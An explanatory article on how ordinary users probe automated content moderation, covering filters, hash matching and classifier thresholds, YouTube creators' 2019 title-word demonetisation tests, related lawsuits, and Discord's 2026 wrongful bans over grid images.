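# How users test the AI systems that moderate them

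## How moderation systems work and how users test them

Content moderation means enforcing an online service's rules about what people post. Platforms such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Discord remove posts, limit how widely they circulate, cover them with warnings and close accounts. Companies that run AI chatbots block requests by similar means. Software now does much of this work. According to a July 2026 account by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, early tools included spam filters, lists of banned words and systems that recognise known illegal images, and machine learning spread from about 2017. In 2020 the pandemic suddenly reduced the number of human moderators at work, so platforms relied much more on automation, and the change became permanent.

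Companies seldom explain individual decisions, so the people affected often try to work out what happened. They repost a picture with one detail changed, ask whether others have had the same trouble, and publish what they infer. Researchers call this everyday algorithm auditing. It interests developers because users sometimes find faults that a company's own testers missed. Users also get things wrong, and a company that acted on every user theory would spend much of its time on faults that don't exist. How much a user's test can establish depends first on how much of the system the user can observe.

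### One upload, step by step

The term *moderation system* covers the whole chain from upload to final decision, including the people involved. Platforms order the steps differently and some leave steps out, but a photograph with a caption typically goes through the following sequence.

A keyword filter compares a post's text, such as its caption, with a list of words and phrases, and a match triggers some action. *TAR on Social Media* (2021), a paper that borrows methods from legal document review, describes these filters as the simplest kind of text classification, prone to embarrassing mistakes and easy for posters to evade. For example, a filter that blocks "shoot" will also block a photographer's advertisement for a photo shoot but miss "sh00t".

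The photograph goes to similarity matching, in which software reduces the image to a short numerical fingerprint, called a hash, and looks for the same or a very close fingerprint in a database of known prohibited material. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) gives two early examples: YouTube's Content ID, which has looked for copyrighted material since 2007, and PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009 to detect child sexual abuse images. One US clearing house for such images has shared over nine million hashes, according to *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Wilde, 2026), an essay on the EU's plans for scanning private messages.

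Matching finds only content already in the database, which *Do You See What I See?* (2022) treats as its most significant characteristic. It also has trouble with near-copies. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of an image with a false health claim, a screenshot of that image with a menu bar at the top, and a third version in which two changed words make the headline true. The software should catch the screenshot and leave the corrected version alone, which is hard because all three look nearly the same.

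A photograph that is not in any database needs a classifier, a model that gives an input a score for belonging to a category, such as nudity or hate speech. This step is unusually easy to see on the social network Bluesky, because part of its moderation software is open source. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports that Bluesky sends each posted image to a commercial classifier from the company Hive, which returns 128 scores in 54 groups. The scores in each group add up to 1. One group, for example, contains "very bloody", "a little bloody", "other blood" and "no blood". A separate program called Automod then applies rules to the scores to label the post or flag it for review.

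Someone must choose a threshold, the score above which the platform acts. When moderating hate speech, platforms have sent posts with lower scores to human reviewers and automatically removed only those with very high scores, according to Kayyali. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, one model predicts whether a post breaks a rule and a different system selects the action, which may be deletion, demotion or human review. Demotion, which users know as shadow banning, means that the platform shows a post or an account to fewer people without telling its owner. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would require much higher confidence before its filters took content down. Raising the threshold in this way can keep a borderline post up even if the written rule and the classifier stay the same.

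Human reviewers take the unclear cases, and Meta (2024) ranks their queue by three main factors, including severity. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, the company removes millions of posts and accounts a day, most of them automatically, without human review, and often before anyone has seen the post. The human share may shrink further, because Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a move to "AI-first enforcement" wherever newer models consistently beat the existing system in tests, though people keep the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts.

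Appeal is the last step, and its quality varies. EFF says the ways for users in the Arabic-speaking world to seek redress have all but collapsed, and it wants human moderators to decide every appeal promptly.

A user sees only the two ends of this chain. She knows what she uploaded, and she learns part of the result, such as whether the platform has removed her post, covered it with a warning, locked her account or rejected her appeal. She can't see the word list, the database, the score, the threshold or the reviewer's queue. She also can't see demotion, because the platform doesn't announce it.

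The steps in a moderation system respond somewhat differently to edits. A word rule lets a post through as soon as the poster changes the word. Image matching usually still recognizes an image after small edits, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) explains, but it should miss a new photograph of the same scene. A classifier's decisions are harder to interpret. When an image scores close to the threshold, a slight change in brightness may change the decision, and a tester who also edited the caption will attribute the result to the caption.

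Repeating a test can also change what it measures. Meta's software acts on new posts that closely resemble a known violation, so a user who uploads a removed photograph again may be testing the matching step rather than whatever caught the photograph the first time. Some errors also aren't caused by the content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled the number of false positives (permitted content or innocent accounts that the system flags) for a very brief period in late 2025. Anyone who ran tests during that period could have found a pattern that disappeared soon afterwards.

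### Why an accurate system flags so many innocent posts

Moderation systems produce many false positives even when they work properly. Suppose people upload 100 million images, of which 1,000 are prohibited. A system that catches 95% of the prohibited images and wrongly flags only 0.01% of the rest will flag 950 prohibited images and about 10,000 permitted ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
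|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Permitted | about 10,000 | about 99,989,000 | 99,999,000 |
| Total | about 10,950 | about 99,989,050 | 100,000,000 |

Of roughly 10,950 flags, 950 are correct, so the system's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) is under 9%. Precision equals *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the base rate (the share of all uploads that are prohibited images), *r* is the share of prohibited images that the system catches, and *f* is the share of permitted images that it wrongly flags. Precision is low here because the base rate is only one in 100,000.

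Overall accuracy does not show the problem. The system in the example is right about 99.99% of uploads, but a useless system that never flagged anything would be right about 99.999% of them. Kayyali therefore warns that a company can advertise a classifier as "99% accurate" and mean any of several different measurements.

If there were 100,000 prohibited images instead of 1,000, the same system's precision would be about 90%. That is close to the average precision Meta reports for all its removals, most of which concern offences far more common than one in 100,000. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts that average at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. The remaining errors are still numerous. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on the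 two platforms in that quarter, and the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of them, which could mean up to 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion posts.

Meta produces its own figures, and its *Precision* (2025) explains the method. Reviewers sample the content the company acted on and relabel each item under the company's policies, so a removal that correctly follows a bad policy counts as correct.

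Raising the threshold reduces wrongful flags but lets more prohibited images through. If a higher threshold cut the wrongful flags in the example to 1,000 but caught only 700 of the prohibited images, precision would rise to about 41% and 300 prohibited images would get through instead of 50. Wilde reports that the cybercrime prosecutors of North Rhine-Westphalia, in Germany, found false positive rates of 5 to 7% in research classifiers for seized material. The developers had tuned these classifiers to miss as little as possible, and the classifiers flagged pictures of flowers. The same office declined to open around 2,300 investigations in 2024 because, although the software had correctly flagged abuse material, someone had hijacked the suspects' accounts to post it.

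The arithmetic also matters for users' tests. If a system flags innocent uploads from ten thousand people, and 30% of all users keep a cat, about 3,000 of those people will keep one too. Thousands of cat owners could then report wrongful flags in a single forum thread. Their reports would not be evidence that cat pictures trigger flags, however strong they looked, until someone compared the share of cat owners among the flagged users with the share among everybody else.

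### What counts as an everyday audit

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) named the practice and defined it broadly, as ordinary users noticing, making sense of or probing harmful behaviour in an algorithm while using it day to day. One of the paper's 15 cases involves a professor who found an advertisement linking her name to an arrest record and went on to run a formal study. Others involve large groups with no technical training. In every case, the investigation begins in ordinary use of the system, and users have a large say in its direction.

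Shen and colleagues divide an audit by users into initiation, raising awareness, hypothesising and testing, and remediation. Hotel guests on Booking.com went through all four phases. Guests who gave every aspect of a bad hotel the lowest mark noticed that the site still scored it 2.5 out of 10 overall (initiation). They had no way to talk to one another on the site, so they complained about the scoring in their hotel reviews (raising awareness). They tried other combinations of marks to see whether the score would fall below 2.5 (hypothesising and testing). Booking.com later lowered the minimum to 1 and let guests set the overall score themselves (remediation), which Shen and colleagues think was probably an indirect result of the audit.

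Many audits skip a phase or stop early, and the amount of attention an audit attracts is a poor guide to whether it was right. From about 2011, small-business owners on the review site Yelp began to believe that Yelp hid their good reviews after they declined to buy advertising. They debated this on Yelp's forums and compared the hidden reviews with the visible ones, while reviewers posted new reviews to see whether they would appear. Some participants suggested a more ordinary explanation, that the filter distrusted reviewers with few friends and no profile picture. The dispute led to lawsuits and wide publicity, but the owners never proved their case. The audit by Booking.com guests, which did prove its case, got very little attention.

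Explanations like the ones on the Yelp forums are folk theories, which users form from their own observations of how an algorithm behaves. Whether a folk theory is true or false, it determines what people think of testing next. People also take on different roles in an audit. Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, read 17,984 tweets from four such audits and found posts that proposed hypotheses, posts that supplied data, and others that spread the findings, put them in context or pressed for a response.

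### Audits that researchers design

Formal audits of algorithms developed from tests for discrimination in housing and employment. In an employment test, a researcher sends employers résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, "Emily" on some and "Lakisha" on others, and compares the replies. The "Lakisha" résumé is a *probe*, an input sent mainly to see how the system reacts. The "Emily" résumé is its *control*, an input that differs from the probe only in the feature being tested. Without the control, the researcher couldn't tell whether the name caused a rejection.

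Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed carrying this method over to internet platforms and described five designs.

| Design | What the auditor does | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the algorithm itself | Companies keep it secret; behaviour depends on the data as well as the code |
| Noninvasive user audit | Surveys users or collects records of their normal use | Nobody varies the input, so causes stay uncertain; people misremember |
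| Scraping audit | Has a program query the platform repeatedly | No random assignment; possible breach of terms of service and US computer-crime law |
| Sock puppet audit | Runs programs that pose as users | Deception and greater legal risk, in exchange for close control of the input |
| Crowdsourced or collaborative audit | Recruits people to run tests and gathers the results | Cost, where the testers want pay |

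Access to the code does not always make clear how a system works. When Reddit published part of its ranking algorithm, expert programmers disagreed in public about what that part did. Sandvig and colleagues thought the crowdsourced audit was the most promising of the five audit designs they considered.

Of the different kinds of audit, the crowdsourced audit is the easiest to confuse with an everyday audit, since both involve many ordinary people. In a crowdsourced audit, researchers choose the question, divide the work into small tasks, and interpret the results. The testers work alone and may not know what the study is for. In an everyday audit, the users choose the question and change direction when they like, often after an argument. Sandvig and colleagues cite the website BiddingForTravel as an early relative of the collaborative audit, but it is much closer to an everyday audit. Customers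 of Priceline, a travel site where buyers named their own price, used BiddingForTravel to report which bids had succeeded. From the pooled reports, they concluded that the "average bid" Priceline displayed as advice was probably false.

Researchers get comparable data by controlling the tasks, but their audits cover only what they thought to ask. Shen and colleagues see an advantage for users here. Some harms appear, or become recognisable as harms, only in a particular social setting that a laboratory can't easily reproduce. Others emerge when people use a system in ways its makers didn't foresee, or when norms change after release. Auditors may also lack the background to know where to look. One product team spent many months on gender and racial bias in its image-captioning software and learned only after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". Twitter's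 staff had also tested the site's photo cropping for bias before users reported in 2020 that it favoured white faces. Hiring crowdworkers doesn't solve the problem, because they may not resemble the system's actual users and they work through structured tasks outside their normal use of technology.

Kayyali writes that advocates from Arabic-speaking countries complained for several years that Meta removed too many posts containing "shaheed", a word with multiple meanings. Meta eventually told its Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, that "shaheed" was the most moderated word on its platforms.

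The advantage has limits, particularly with systems that generate text or images. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) notes that no fixed pool of auditors can cover the range of possible inputs, and that people must invent harmful requests themselves, which is more of a burden than reviewing existing content. It is also easier for people to notice a fault than to explain it.

### Four kinds of claim

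Beekeepers on a video app might find that their clips keep disappearing, and that several of the lost clips had captions with the word "smoker", the name of a tool that calms bees with smoke. They could then make claims about the trigger, the mechanism, the extent or the motive behind the disappearances, and these claims need very different evidence.

The *trigger* is the input that causes the system to act, here the word "smoker" in a caption. Users are well placed to test whether a word has this effect. Each member films two similar clips, tosses a coin to decide which caption gets the word, posts both, and reports what happened. The clips are new so that the app can't simply recognise a video it has already removed, and the coin toss stops members from giving the word to the clip they already expect the app to remove.

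The *mechanism* is how the system gets from that input to the removal. The beekeepers may think the app has a list of tobacco words, but a classifier trained on cigarette advertisements could also react to the caption, especially beside visible smoke. Posting the word under a video of an empty field would help distinguish these explanations. If that clip is also removed, a word list becomes more likely, though a classifier that reads only captions would produce the same result.

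*Extent* means how many people the fault affects, and which ones. Forty beekeepers with missing clips show that something happens, but finding out how often also requires counting the beekeepers who wrote "smoker" and lost nothing. Shen and colleagues make a related distinction between instance-based and comparison-based audits. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as "gorillas", a single case was enough to demand a correction. The professor with the arrest-record advertisement had to search for many names and compare the rates before she could claim discrimination, and most users lack the statistics for that.

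The *motive* is why the company built the system that way. Suppose the beekeepers suspect that a honey brand has paid the app to hide amateurs. They can't test this with uploads, because the removals would look the same if an engineer had copied a list of tobacco words from another product without considering how it would affect beekeepers. Internal documents or testimony from staff might settle it. The Yelp owners claimed both a trigger (turning down an advertising offer) and a motive (pressuring them to buy), and they could not rerun the sales call with everything else held constant. The Booking.com guests claimed only that the lowest marks produced a 2.5, which anyone with a hotel to review could check.

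## YouTube creators test which words cost them advertising income

YouTube shares advertising income with creators whose channels are large enough, which in 2020 meant at least 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year. *Demonetisation* means that YouTube removes or restricts the advertising on a video. The video stays up, but its creator earns little or nothing from it. The rules for carrying advertising are stricter than the rules for posting, and they limit swearing, violence, sexual suggestion and sensitive subjects in both the video and its title.

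An automated check makes the initial decision. *Paying Attention to the Algorithm Behind the Curtain* (Dunna, Keith and colleagues, 2022) describes how it worked in 2020. A creator could upload a video as "unlisted", which hid it from the general public, and get a decision within 20 to 60 minutes. If the video failed, a yellow dollar icon appeared beside it on the creator's dashboard. The creator could then appeal to a human reviewer, publish the video anyway, or edit it and ask for another automated decision.

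Creators learn more than most people whose posts go through a moderation system, because they get a yes or no for each upload before the public has seen it and can try again as often as they like. Speed matters because a video collects most of its views in the first day or two, so an appeal can succeed after the creator has lost most of the advertising income.

From about September 2016, creators complained to one another that YouTube was demonetising LGBTQ videos that followed its rules. Some began to avoid certain words. One creator, Petty Paige, flashed YouTube's yellow demonetisation icon on screen to direct viewers to a document explaining her odd vocabulary. In August 2019 Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, denied in an interview that certain words in a title would demonetise a video. Three people had already spent much of that summer testing whether such words had that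 effect.

### Fifteen thousand very short videos

The three were Andrew, who ran the channel YouTube Analyzed; Sealow, the head of a small research firm; and Een, of the commentary channel Nerd City. According to The Verge's *YouTube moderation bots punish videos tagged as ‘gay’ or ‘lesbian,’ study finds*, Andrew tested about 15,300 words by hand between 2 June and 5 July 2019. He took them from Webster's Dictionary, Urban Dictionary and Google search results. Sealow then used a program to test a second round of 14,000 words from 6 to 21 July. The creators' statement, quoted in Boing Boing's *YouTube demonetizing videos where LGBTQ keywords are said* (2019), gives the exact number of words Andrew tested as 15,296, "one by one".

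The creators used each word as the title of a separate unlisted video. The videos lasted one or two seconds and had no picture or sound that could cause trouble with advertisers, so the title was the obvious reason for any demonetisation. Tubefilter's *Nerd City Calls On YouTube For More Demonetization Transparency* (2019) reports that the creators uploaded the videos to a channel that had never had a manual review or a demonetisation problem, and waited about two hours for each decision.

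About 900 words, or roughly 6%, failed. "Gay" failed consistently. "Lesbian", "bisexual" and "queer" gave mixed results but usually passed, and "transgender" usually passed. "Straight" and "heterosexual" passed. Other results were harder to make sense of. "Abortion" always failed, but "abortions" always passed. "Bold" and "Colorado" failed, while at least two anti-gay slurs passed.

The creators also tested full titles. *Give Everybody [..] a Little Bit More Equity* (Kingsley, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) describes this test, based on the creators' own report. The creators took 100 titles from the top search results for "gay", "lesbian" and "LGBTQ" and checked that the videos behind them followed YouTube's rules. (Tubefilter says the titles were made up.) They uploaded test videos under these titles, and 33 failed, including "Top 10 Lesbian Couples in Hollywood Who Got Married", according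 to The Independent. They then replaced the LGBTQ words with words such as "happy" and "friend" and uploaded the same videos again, and all 33 passed.

Nerd City published the results in late September 2019 in a video called "YouTube's Biggest Lie", along with a spreadsheet of the words and a written analysis. Sealow and Een said they did not believe that YouTube or Wojcicki was homophobic, although the video's title sounds like an accusation of bad faith. They blamed how the classifier had learned and asked YouTube to be more open about what causes demonetisation.

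### What YouTube denied

YouTube's spokesperson said the company was proud of its LGBTQ+ creators and took such concerns very seriously, but stated, "We do not have a list of LGBTQ+-related words that trigger demonetization". The spokesperson said YouTube used machine learning to compare videos with its advertising guidelines, and constantly evaluated its systems to make sure they reflected its policies without unfair bias. The spokesperson also said the systems sometimes made mistakes, so YouTube encouraged creators to appeal, and that successful appeals helped improve the systems.

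YouTube also told reporters that the check used many signals. The company said that before launching a new classifier for advertising decisions, it compared results for a sample of videos by LGBTQ creators with results for videos from across the site. It maintained that it was treating videos with and without LGBTQ themes fairly and had extensively trained the people who decided appeals.

Most of this is compatible with what the creators found. They had shown that changing a word could change the outcome, which could happen without the list of words that YouTube denied using. Sealow didn't think there was such a list either. He thought a classifier scored each video from 0 to 1 for how likely a human reviewer was to demonetise it, and that videos above some threshold, perhaps 0.35, failed. The creators also warned readers not to treat their spreadsheet as a list of banned words.

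Sealow also suggested how a harmless word could raise the score. Some LGBTQ creators talk openly about sex, and human reviewers had confirmed that their videos were unsuitable for advertising. Reviewers had done the same with hateful videos about LGBTQ people. The word "gay" would therefore appear often in rejected videos, and a classifier trained on those decisions could learn to count it against a video that contained neither sex nor hatred. The creators suggested that news about attacks on LGBTQ people, such as the Pulse nightclub shooting in Florida, might have had a similar effect, but they didn't test either idea.

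The comparison YouTube described could miss such a fault because it sampled videos by LGBTQ *creators*, and many of those videos presumably have titles that don't mention LGBTQ topics. The word tests concerned LGBTQ *content*. They could not show whether YouTube treated LGBTQ people differently, because the testers uploaded both versions to the same kind of test channel.

### How much one changed word can prove

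The 100-title test was controlled, since each replacement video differed from the original only in the suspect words. Chance is a poor explanation for the result. If the wording made no difference and the check failed a random third of all uploads, about 11 of the 33 failed videos should have failed again. The probability that none would is 0.67 to the power of 33, or about one in half a million.

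The creators uploaded the original titles first, so a change in the system between the two rounds is harder to rule out. They could have checked for one by uploading some of the originals again at the end, or limited its effect by uploading both versions in random order. Replacing "gay" with "happy" also adds a cheerful word, which may itself lower the score. Deleting "gay", or replacing it with "straight", would help to show whether the effect came from removing "gay" or adding "happy".

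The spreadsheet of single words is weaker evidence because some words may have failed by chance. If the check failed 1% of blank videos for reasons unrelated to their titles, about 150 of the 15,296 words tested would be on the list by accident, possibly including "bold" and "Colorado". Retesting every failed word would remove nearly all of these accidental entries, provided that one random failure didn't make another more likely.

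A word that fails every time on one channel may be harmless on another. For illustration, if "gay" added 0.12 to the score and the threshold were Sealow's 0.35, a blank video that started at 0.28 on a channel with little history would reach 0.40 and fail. A cookery video that started at 0.10 on a channel with years of approved uploads would reach only 0.22 and pass. Testing with blank videos may also exaggerate the importance of the title, because the classifier has little else to assess. The 900 words are best understood as words that were enough to push a nearly empty video over the threshold on the test channel in the summer of 2019.

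Some further tests would help to separate a word list from a learned association.

| Test | Expected from a simple word list | Expected from a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Put the same word in many different titles | Every title fails | Some fail, depending on the other words |
| Combine words that pass on their own | The combination passes | Some combinations fail |
| Try related terms that few people would think to list, such as the names of Pride events | They pass | Some fail |
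| Misspell the word | It passes | It may still fail |
| Use the same title on channels with different histories | The results match | The results may differ |

The 2019 results already fit a classifier better than a fixed list. A list containing all the LGBTQ words in the 100 titles would have failed every title, but 67 passed. A list containing only "gay" would have missed the title about lesbian couples. "Lesbian" on its own sometimes passed and sometimes failed, which a fixed list can't explain unless someone edited it during the tests. The results could also come from a combined system, in which a list handles a few words and a classifier handles the rest.

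It was reasonable to suspect a list because Google, which owns YouTube, used blocklists elsewhere on the site. The Markup's *How We Discovered Google’s Hate Blocklist for Ad Placements on YouTube* (2021) examined the tool advertisers use to choose where their ads run. Google blocked some hate terms in that tool, but the reporters easily got around all but three of the blocks. A companion article, *How We Discovered Google’s Social Justice Blocklist for YouTube Ad Placements* (2021), distinguishes this tool from demonetisation, so the finding doesn't contradict YouTube's denial.

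### Studies of creators and of published videos

Kingsley and colleagues interviewed 20 YouTube creators in August and September 2021 and analysed 580 tweets, about 30 videos and 10 news articles. The most common folk theory about LGBTQ demonetisation was that YouTube's software treated particular words as signs of sexual content. The researchers did not repeat the 2019 tests or verify the results, so their study is evidence of what creators believed and how they behaved.

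Their behaviour makes the problem harder to measure. LGBTQ interviewees said that YouTube had not demonetised them, but also that they didn't make LGBTQ videos, partly because they feared losing income. If creators avoid a subject or disguise the words, a low rate of demonetisation among published videos may mean only that the riskiest videos are missing.

Between 22 July and 9 September 2020, Dunna and colleagues followed 354,884 published videos from 9,695 channels, deliberately including many channels that people had linked to in political or banned Reddit communities. At that time, YouTube showed advertisements only on videos that earned money for their creators, so the researchers could identify these videos by looking in each video's web page for the code that loads advertisements. They checked every video at least every two hours and loaded its page five times at each check.

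About 0.5% of the videos lost their advertising after publication, and more than a quarter of those later got it back, which Dunna and colleagues read as a sign of many false positives. Channels with over a million subscribers lost advertising on 0.33% of their videos and recovered it in 41% of those cases, compared with 0.47% and 20% for channels with fewer than 100,000. YouTube prioritises high-traffic videos for human review, which may explain part of the gap in recoveries. After a demonetisation, growth in a channel's views fell by about 12 percentage points relative to other channels, though the margin of error ran from 1 to 21 points.

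The study found almost no difference for LGBTQ content. Of the 740 videos whose captions contained words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "trans", 0.512%, or about four, lost advertising, compared with an average of 0.50%. But with so few videos, even a true rate of twice the average would be expected to produce only seven or eight cases, so the researchers could easily have missed a difference of that size.

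Dunna and colleagues also looked for words that always led to demonetisation and found none. The title word with the highest rate was "spiderman", with 30% of 56 videos demonetised, followed by "mobs" and "mcgregor". Several of the top words concerned films and sporting events, where copyright claims are a likely cause. They therefore concluded that YouTube did not demonetise videos solely because of words in their titles.

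That conclusion applies to a different stage from the one the creators tested. If a video failed at upload and its creator published it anyway, it had no advertising to lose. The researchers put such videos in a group of 40,851 that never carried advertising during the study, and left the group out of their rates because they couldn't tell whether the software or the creator had kept advertising off the videos. A word list that operated only at upload would therefore not show up in their figures, and neither would the learned association that Sealow described. The study also took place a year after the word tests, when YouTube was relying more on automation because of the pandemic.

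Its most troubling result concerned videos about Islam, a subject the 2019 creators had not focused on. These videos lost advertising at a rate of 4.2%, more than eight times the average, and only 1.9% of those demonetised got it back, compared with an average of 30%. Basketball videos lost advertising even more often, but many showed footage of professional games and probably infringed copyright. The researchers watched the videos most typical of the Islam topic and could find no reason for the demonetisation.

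### Why the courts did not decide whether the system was biased

In August 2019, shortly before Nerd City published its video, a group of LGBTQ creators sued YouTube and Google in California. In *Divino v. Google* they alleged that YouTube had restricted and demonetised their videos because of their sexual orientation or gender identity. The court dismissed an early version of the complaint in 2021 and let them amend it.

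The next ruling came in September 2022. Goldman (2022) reports in *Court Again Rejects Lawsuit Over YouTube's Allegedly Discriminatory Content Moderation* that the judge thought the allegations of intentional discrimination were "very thin" but just plausible enough to state a claim under California's civil rights law. The creators had alleged, for example, that YouTube restricted videos about subjects as harmless as drinking tea. The claim still failed because Section 230, a US law, protects online services from liability for decisions about publishing other people's content.

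The remaining claim was that YouTube had not dealt with the creators in good faith under its contract with them. The court dismissed it in July 2023 and did not let the creators try again, according to Goldman (2023), in *Court Finally Rejects “Discrimination” Lawsuit Against YouTube*. YouTube's guidelines promised to treat everyone equally regardless of subject or background, but YouTube added that promise in 2021, two years after the creators sued. Goldman expected the creators to appeal. The case ended before any court examined how the classifier worked, so the dismissal did not settle whether the classifier was biased.

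In *Newman v. Google*, Black and Hispanic creators alleged racial discrimination and submitted a chart comparing 32 of their restricted videos with 58 unrestricted videos by users they classified as white. The judge accepted that an algorithm could discriminate by race but called the chart useless in the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss the Fifth Amended Complaint* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023). Large corporations had posted 26 of the 58 comparison videos, and one pair matched a video accusing YouTube of sabotage with a tutorial on contacting YouTube's support staff. A few pairs, including some boxing videos, were reasonably well matched, but the judge would not infer anything from them without knowing how YouTube treated the same users' other videos.

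Goldman makes a similar objection to the evidence in *Divino*, arguing that anyone can find some inconsistent decisions on a site with so many videos and inevitable mistakes. This is a good argument against hand-picked comparisons, but it has less force against the 100-title test, where the creators chose the titles before they knew which would fail and then changed only the words in question. The *Newman* judge raised another problem, which applies to any old test. The creators in that case relied partly on statements YouTube had allegedly made in 2017, and he replied that "In machine-learning years, four years is an eternity."

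### Repeating the tests in 2026

In 2026 YouTube still applies its advertising guidelines to a video's thumbnail, title, description and tags as well as to the video itself, and creators can still ask a person to review an automated decision. YouTube's *Monetization systems or ‘the ads algorithm’ explained* describes the reviewer as a trained policy specialist whose decision is final if it differs from the software's.

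Human reviewers may also become involved earlier than they did in 2019. Since 10 March 2025, YouTube has given some videos an additional review, which a person may carry out, before it decides about advertising. The change covers private videos, and a decision can take up to 24 hours. YouTube introduced the review to make decisions more accurate, but it also makes word tests harder to interpret. Someone who uploads a blank two-second video called "gay" can no longer assume that only software has judged it, and a reviewer who sees hundreds of blank videos from one channel may reject them for that reason alone.

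Researchers outside YouTube also can no longer tell whether a video is monetised by checking it for advertisements, because in November 2020 the company began to allow them on videos that earn their creators nothing. The dashboard icon still shows whether a video is monetised, but only the channel's owner can see it. A new study of words in titles would therefore need many creators to cooperate. They could upload videos with matched titles in random order from channels with different histories, and record each result and how long it took.

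## Discord users trace wrongful bans to images of grids

Discord users can lose their whole account over a single flagged upload, whereas people testing YouTube lost nothing when a video failed and could upload the next one. Discord is a chat service popular with people who play video games, and some users also depend on it for work. It has more than 200 million monthly users, according to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*.

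In early July 2026, many users reported that Discord had banned them after they posted harmless pictures containing grids. One Reddit user blamed a picture of a chessboard. The Verge's *Discord accidentally banned over 8,000 people for posting grids* reproduces the picture. Others had posted game textures or inventory screens from the game Minecraft, which show a player's items in rows of square slots.

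A user called Tall Cow drew wide attention to the problem with a post on X claiming that Discord's AI moderation mistook any image of a square grid for malicious content and permanently banned whoever had posted it. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) reports one user's claim that Discord had treated a Minecraft screenshot as child sexual abuse material. More people then came forward, including a game developer known as JDBRYANT. *AI版主出包！Discord坦承審核Bug，大量用戶因無害圖片遭誤封* (楊, 2026) reports that the list of suspect images soon included spreadsheets and the grey-and-white squares that mark transparency in image editors.

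Discord admitted the error in a thread on X, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) dates to 7 July. The company had wrongly banned around 200 accounts over the weekend, and around 8,200 more between May and the week before. It said it had lifted all of these bans. X users disputed this in a note attached to the thread, and LevelUp's *Discord Unknowingly Banned Thousands of Users for Weeks* found people in the comments who were still locked out. It is unclear whether the same fault had caused their bans.

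### How a harmless picture led to a ban

The full thread survives in donn's copy in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*, a post on the discussion site Tildes. In the thread, Discord explained that it flags images by similarity matching. It acknowledged that this can produce false matches, and said that a staff member therefore always reviews a flagged image before Discord takes any action. In July the process went wrong at two points after the false match.

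| Stage | What Discord intended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The software finds a resemblance to known harmful material | It flags the image for review | It flagged harmless images |
| The image waits for a reviewer | The user temporarily can't upload anything | Discord banned the account |
| The reviewer clears the image | The user can upload again | The ban stayed in place |

Discord blamed "the same bug" for the second and third failures. Several news reports, including 楊's, describe two separate bugs.

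The false matches alone would have caused little harm. Discord's figures come to about 8,400 accounts in two months, or roughly one for every 24,000 monthly users, and without the bug those people would have lost the ability to upload for a while. The serious fault was in the software that carried out the penalty. Users could see only the picture and the ban, so it was natural for them to blame the system that had scanned the picture.

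Discord was in a much better position to notice the fault. Its reviewers had cleared these accounts, so a routine search for cleared accounts that were still banned would have exposed it in May, whatever the images showed. The company conceded that it "should have caught this sooner". It did not say in the thread what the other harmless images were, which matching tool had wrongly flagged them, or what had introduced the bug.

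### The grid theory and Discord's figures

Stanislav Vishnevskiy, Discord's co-founder and chief technology officer, confirmed the trigger users had identified, writing in a post that the company had banned about 200 people over grid-like images that weekend. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* quotes the post.

Tall Cow's claim that *any* grid would trigger a ban was almost certainly too strong. If just one in 2,000 of Discord's monthly users posted a grid that weekend, that would be 100,000 people, and 200 bans would mean that 99.8% of them kept their accounts. The real number of people who posted grids is unknown, but it is unlikely to be small because so many Discord users play Minecraft.

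Users had less evidence for their explanation of why grids caused trouble. The popular theory was that offenders had used grid patterns to disguise abusive images, so the software had learned to flag grids. Both 楊 and LevelUp report this as speculation. Discord did not confirm it. The company's own explanation was that the pictures happened to resemble something in its collection of known material, which would not require the software to have learned to flag grids.

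Antipov (2026), in *Загрузили фото шахматной доски в Discord?*, suggests that repeated squares in strong contrast might give a chessboard a fingerprint close to that of a prohibited picture. This is plausible, but Antipov gives no source for it. Alternatively, someone may have added a harmless grid to the database by mistake. That would help explain why grids became a problem so suddenly, but there is no direct evidence for it either.

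It is also unclear whether the fault involved AI in the sense users meant, because Discord had at least two tools that could have produced the false matches. Discord's *How We Leverage Machine Learning to Fight Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023) describes fingerprint matching with PhotoDNA and similar software, and a newer machine-learning model that judges how alike two images are partly from what they depict. In Semafor's *How advances in AI can make content moderation harder — and easier*, an interview from October 2023, Discord's head of safety said such comparisons are useful because an image that looks similar to known abuse material may itself be abuse material that nobody has catalogued yet. "Similarity matching", the term used in the 2026 thread, fits both tools. Dellinger noticed that Discord and Vishnevskiy seemed to avoid the word "AI", although the company had used it about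 its moderation before.

Uploading grids with different colours, proportions and numbers of squares might have helped users tell these explanations apart. An accidental match with one stored fingerprint should affect a fairly narrow range of patterns, while a model that had learned to flag grids should react to many kinds. The July reports describe people comparing bans they had already received, which could reveal a common feature but not how much the picture had to change before the bans stopped.

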